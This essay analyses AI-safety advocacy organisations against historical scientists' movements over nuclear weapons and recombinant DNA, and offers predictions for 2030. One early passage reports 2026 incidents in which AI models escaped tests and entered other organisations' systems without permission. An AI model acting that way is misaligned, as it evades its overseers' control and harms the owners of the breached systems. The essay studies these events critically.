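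Exaggeration is another problem. When the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose work the letter cited, objected that it dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected the harm AI was already doing to workers and minorities. FLI has sometimes made itself easier to criticise. It calls itself the world's oldest AI think tank, though MIRI is fourteen years older. FLI's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reported a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, 73 percent wanted robust regulation and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Those results are strong, but Tegmark turned the last figure into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was unsure or wanted any change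 as an opponent of the race.

The incidents of 2026 did more for the groups' credibility than any letter. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had similar cases. There are now documented cases of AI systems escaping their makers' control, mostly from the companies' own reports, whereas before that summer a sceptic could dismiss the idea as fiction. The incidents show that the best-funded laboratories in the world could not reliably keep a model inside a test, which had been one of the more disputed premises of the argument that AI will cause human extinction. They do not show that this conclusion is true, and the companies did regain control.

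### Experts or a crowd

Most people in the field once thought it best to leave the public out. They worked through laboratories, think tanks and officials, and some feared that publicity would only start a race. The organisations now disagree about whether to try to build a mass movement.

The best evidence on which warnings about AI move the public comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk moved people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children moved them most. Polls regularly find that about 60 percent of people are worried about losing control of AI, so disbelief is not the problem. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Anti-nuclear campaigners in 1983 had an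 advantage because many people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Several of the researchers work for groups that run public campaigns, which gives them a stake in the result, and they ran the test before the incidents of 2026.

The writer Anton Leicht draws the opposite lesson from the same facts. He argues that if extinction does not move people, a popular movement will focus on data centres and children's chatbots, and any law it wins may leave extinction out. He also thinks a clumsy movement could lose the field's best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. Leicht is probably right about what a popular movement will ask for. But the expert strategy was tried between 2023 and 2025, and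 its main American gain was an executive order that the next president cancelled.

Violence has made the argument more urgent. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about AI and extinction and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. CAIS had earlier faced a milder form of the problem with John Sherman, a former television producer it hired to lead its public engagement. It parted with him after little more than two weeks, once clips surfaced in which he said that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words. The nuclear scientists' groups had radical allies too, but physicists who predicted nuclear war did not usually name private citizens who could be attacked at home.

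FLI has chosen to seek broad public support. In February 2026 it started a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, and in March it joined the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Christian groups and PauseAI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Kleinman's statement on the midterms mentions AI companions for children, lost jobs and unwanted data centres but not superintelligence, as Leicht predicted. However, FLI also issued statements in June and September on AI systems that improve themselves, and it still funds research on how people could lose control of them, so it is too early to call this mission drift.

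## What the earlier cases predict for AI organisations

Ten organisations are too few to establish a rule, but their histories suggest what may happen to the groups now warning about AI. Some of these predictions are specific enough that they could be proved wrong by about 2030. Several writers have already drawn lessons for AI from the older cases, but they disagree about whether scientists who hold no office can change much.

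### Do scientists need power of their own?

The most pessimistic account is Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's report *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, which describes how Szilard, Bohr and other physicists failed to influence nuclear policy in the 1940s. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, a review for people worried about AI, gives their conclusion as "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker".

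Lerangis makes a similar case in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), where he compares Szilard with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research. In 1940 Bush wanted a new research organisation that reported directly to the president. He first won over people in the military, Congress and the administration, then got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. Szilard tried to see Truman in 1945 but met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, instead. Szilard proposed that scientists advise the cabinet on nuclear weapons. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" made a bad impression. Lerangis thinks Bush succeeded because he understood government and had an organisation behind him, while Szilard had only signatures to support him.

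But Bush also asked for much less. He offered to develop weapons and left their use to politicians and generals, so his success does not show that a better-connected Szilard could have stopped the bombing. The scientists in these cases also worked on a secret wartime project and could not appeal to Congress or the public. In peacetime, scientists without official power helped to change the reactor cooling standard, the rules on recombinant DNA and the way governments measured nuclear tests. Langosco accepts only a weaker version of the thesis, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. The older cases support that version. Lerangis himself points out that Szilard did better after the war, once he began founding organisations. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* also concludes that scientists can often do more by creating institutions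 than by joining the policy process directly.

A good counterexample to the strong version in AI would be a binding law that an outside group proposed in detail and the leading companies opposed. California's 2025 law comes close, but the governor signed it only after vetoing a stronger bill that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had co-sponsored.

### Workers who can leave

AI researchers may have a kind of power that Szilard lacked, because their employers compete for them. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives several examples. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Defense Department programme, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Also in April, fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed it was working on autonomous weapons with an arms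 company. KAIST soon promised not to develop such weapons.

Belfield attributes these successes to scarce skills and a shared culture. Companies could not easily replace the people who objected, and many of them knew each other from the same few conferences. They were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

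The physicists who refused to work on Reagan's missile defence were also numerous and united, but other people could do the work. Belfield saw that the same might happen in AI as universities trained more specialists. He also expected influence to become harder as the subject grew less new and more partisan. The replacements he had in mind were human, though, and AI systems now do part of the research themselves. METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up was probably due to AI doing AI research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

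In the short run this may increase a researcher's leverage, since a company loses more when someone who directs many AI agents leaves. OpenAI's staff showed this year that they could still make a senior executive change his plans. But if AI goes on to do most of the work, a threat to resign will matter much less, so researchers probably have more leverage now than they will later.

### Calls to stop research

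AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes the five cases its author could find. In three of them, experts disagreed about the size of the risk and some asked for a halt. Biologists stopped their experiments in 1974, but AI companies ignored the pause letter of 2023. In the third case, people wanted to send radio messages to possible alien civilisations. Around 2006, some of their colleagues asked for a conference on the dangers and were largely ignored. A committee drafted a principle that an international body should decide whether to send such messages, but nobody adopted it, and the most recent known message went out in 2017.

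Three cases are weak evidence, but the difference between them has a plausible explanation. In 1974, only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and most relied on the same funder. Nobody had comparable leverage over the people sending messages, or over the AI companies in 2023. Voluntary halts are therefore likely to fail when those who ignore them lose nothing. A year-long voluntary halt by all the leading AI companies would be strong evidence against this prediction.

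AI Impacts also collects the limits scientists have put on such risks. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory during the war, reportedly said he would have abandoned the atomic bomb if the chance of it igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million. The figure comes from an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, and the physicist Hans Bethe later denied there was any such probability. In 1999 a group of physicists called two in 100 million a "safe and stringent" upper bound on the chance that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, objected that even that bound implied 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would run an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

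By contrast, the median AI researcher in one survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 to 10 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the survey asked what researchers expected, not what they would accept. Kent also suggested agreeing on acceptable limits on risk well in advance, with help from experts who have no stake in the experiment. AI Impacts found few attempts to set such a limit for AI. An outside group could propose one, which would give officials something more specific to decide on than a general warning.

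### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who studies the International Atomic Energy Agency, warns against simple comparisons between nuclear technology and AI. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she notes one common objection, that states controlled most of the dangerous nuclear technology in the 1950s, while industry drives AI. A physicist could change the whole American weapons programme by persuading the president, but an AI group has to persuade several competing companies, or get a government to restrain them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' campaign on reactor cooling is a closer precedent than campaigns over the bomb, since private firms built the reactors. But those firms needed federal licences, so one hearing could change the rules for all of them.

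The heads of AI companies are also in a different position from the atomic scientists. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) compares today's alarmed researchers with Manhattan Project scientists who felt powerless to impose limits. The comparison fits many employees, but Sam Altman and Dario Amodei direct the development of the technology they have signed warnings about. They have choices that Szilard never had, although they can say that rivals would carry on without them.

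AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Röhrlich thinks people exaggerate how far the bombing persuaded leaders to stop nuclear weapons spreading, since the International Atomic Energy Agency was not set up until 1957. She adds that governments eventually adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof. Eisenhower's proposal for the agency also helped to make nuclear technology respectable. AI groups risk doing the same for AI when they endorse a government's or a company's safety scheme.

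Many AI critics work in the industry or live on its wealth, and some earlier critics of weapons had similar ties. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses a new book of the same name by Benjamin Wilson, a Harvard historian of science. Wilson found that Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, whose 1968 article did so much to discredit missile defence, had contracts with weapons makers at the time. The draft they submitted to *Scientific American* favoured the weapon, and the editors steered it towards opposition. Later scientists who took the two men as models of independence did not know this. AI critics' ties to the industry are probably larger, but they are easier to see, so readers can allow for them. Matias, who wants permanent jobs for independent evaluators, acknowledges that he too is making a financial argument.

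Access to evidence may be a bigger problem. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its October investigation, in return for the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers go faster, which is a legitimate reason but also suits the company. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how far they rested on missing evidence. The union, by contrast, could quote from the public hearings on reactors. Outside critics of AI will know only what companies let them see unless legislators use their power to demand documents.

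### Seven predictions

| Prediction | Who it applies to most | What would count against it by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Access shrinks when governments have their own experts | METR, the Safe AI Forum | Governments with well-staffed AI institutes still consult outside groups before major decisions |
| Groups suffer when a patron leaves or becomes a liability | MIRI, CAIS, other groups relying on Coefficient Giving or Anthropic's shareholders | A major funder leaves or is disgraced, and most of its main grantees replace the money within two years |
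| Most survivors broaden | The Future of Life Institute (FLI), CAIS, MIRI | Most surviving groups still spend three-quarters of their money on catastrophic risk |
| Independent groups lose critics to companies and governments | METR, the Centre for the Governance of AI | Many of those who left publish criticism of their new employers, or come back |
| Researchers' leverage falls as AI does more of their work | Staff of the leading AI companies | A staff protest stops a major project at a company where AI does most of the research |
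| Useful products and trained successors outlast campaigns | METR, FLI | Open letters still influence officials who have stopped using METR's measurements |
| Standing falls if the danger seems to recede | All of them, especially MIRI | Two years pass without a serious incident, and donations and access hold up |

The prediction that outside groups lose influence once governments set up their own official channels rests on two cases. The Federation of American Scientists mattered less to leading physicists after Eisenhower brought them inside the White House, and Pugwash was less useful once official arms talks had begun. But the federation had other troubles in those years, including with the FBI. METR now works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, and the prediction implies that both will need it less as they learn to do more themselves.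 The United States is a poor place to test this, because a change of president can end a group's access whether or not the government has good advisers.

AI groups already lost one patron when FTX collapsed. The next loss could be worse because so much of the field's money depends on the value of AI companies. A crash in their shares would cut donations just when the public might conclude that AI was overhyped, while a boom would bring in money but make the donors' financial interests more embarrassing. FLI is less exposed than most because its largest donor cannot take his gift back. If no major funder leaves or gets into trouble before 2030, this prediction will remain untested.

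Judging by Pugwash, money may matter less to an organisation's influence than to its survival. Karnofsky doubts that such bargains are still common, since leading scientists would now have little trouble raising $500,000 a year for similar conferences. He is probably right about fundraising. But Pugwash was cheap mainly because its participants had salaries elsewhere and host countries paid for many meetings, and it was useful because some participants were trusted by their governments. The dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists could have both advantages. If the Chinese and US governments adopt a limit first raised in those dialogues, while expensive campaigns in Washington achieve nothing comparable, that will be another case of substantial influence on a small budget.

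It will be hard to judge by 2030 whether AI groups have broadened their work. All five nuclear groups that never closed took on new subjects, but the *Bulletin* added climate change to its Clock only after sixty years. AI groups can also change their purpose without leaving AI, by moving from extinction to jobs or children's chatbots, so the table uses spending as the test. MIRI has so far narrowed its work instead. Older groups are also expanding into AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) offers lessons from the nuclear age, and the federation can compete with the new groups for grants and officials' time.

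Researchers who join a company often give up the freedom to criticise it. Belfield notes that technology firms widely use non-disclosure agreements, which can keep people quiet even after they leave. Eisenhower's advisers accepted similar limits in return for secret information. Such moves may still benefit the world, because an insider can fix a fault that no outsider knows about, but the independent group loses someone who could explain it in public.

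METR's chart of "time horizons" is the AI groups' best candidate for a lasting product. It shows the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists, people who fear disaster and chief executives all cite the chart, often for claims it does not support. Outsiders can also check it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

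METR's chart resembles the federation's estimates of nuclear arsenals, which people on all sides use, but it needs far more updating. Warhead counts change slowly, while METR has to keep finding harder tasks and comparing the models it tests with people who can do them. The chart could be obsolete within a few years even if METR does everything right. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes another possible product, a way to measure how well automated monitors watch over AI systems.

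Fear of recombinant DNA faded because experiments were reassuring, but fear of nuclear war faded after 1991 even though the weapons remained. Fear of AI could also fade after a few quiet years, whether or not the danger had passed. MIRI argues that safety methods may work well until the first system able to kill everyone, so a quiet period should not reassure its staff, but it could easily reassure its donors. AI groups could protect their credibility by saying now what evidence would make them less worried. Several of the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 later changed their minds in public, which gave people who had trusted them some reason to believe that the risk was lower than first feared.

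### Decades in a few years

Many of these patterns took decades to appear, and AI organisations may not have that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November update adds tasks that would take people far longer. Three more years at the original rate would mean nine more doublings, or roughly a five-hundredfold increase in the length of task a model can complete, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

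MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), imagine the twentieth century running at ten times its actual speed. In their scenario, the Manhattan Project drops its first bomb three months after it starts, and Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev over Cuba. At that speed, the federation would have had a budget of $7,000 less than two and a half years after its founding.

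AI groups have already seen funding and policy come and go quickly. The FTX Future Fund opened and failed within a year, and President Biden's executive order lasted about fifteen months. Some earlier cases also moved fast. The Emergency Committee lasted five years, and many biologists went from supporting a halt to lobbying against a law in three. The biologists changed position quickly largely because evidence about the danger arrived quickly. The same could happen with AI, and the evidence could either raise or lower concern.

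The evidence that AI research is about to speed up dramatically is strong but incomplete. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful (also reported by Newsroom America). But in a year, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such work. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, based on the Anthropic investigation. He still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could plausibly limit how much progress then speeds up.

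Even very fast progress would not speed everything up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if technology accelerates while people do not, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections would still be held on schedule, treaties would still need ratification, and it would still take years to train an expert or earn an official's trust. Some of the patterns in the earlier cases would therefore play out faster than others. Researchers could lose their leverage, or the public could lose its fear, within a year or two. Succession might hardly matter, because the founders would still be in charge when governments made the most important decisions.

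This makes it difficult for an AI group to plan. A group that expects thirty years of work should build up reserves and train successors, while one that expects three should spend its money and put specific proposals in front of officials now. In 2024 and 2025 MIRI acted more like a group that expected three years, since it drew down its savings to pay for its campaign. The older cases lend that choice some support, because groups that had a proposal ready when officials needed one often gained influence early.
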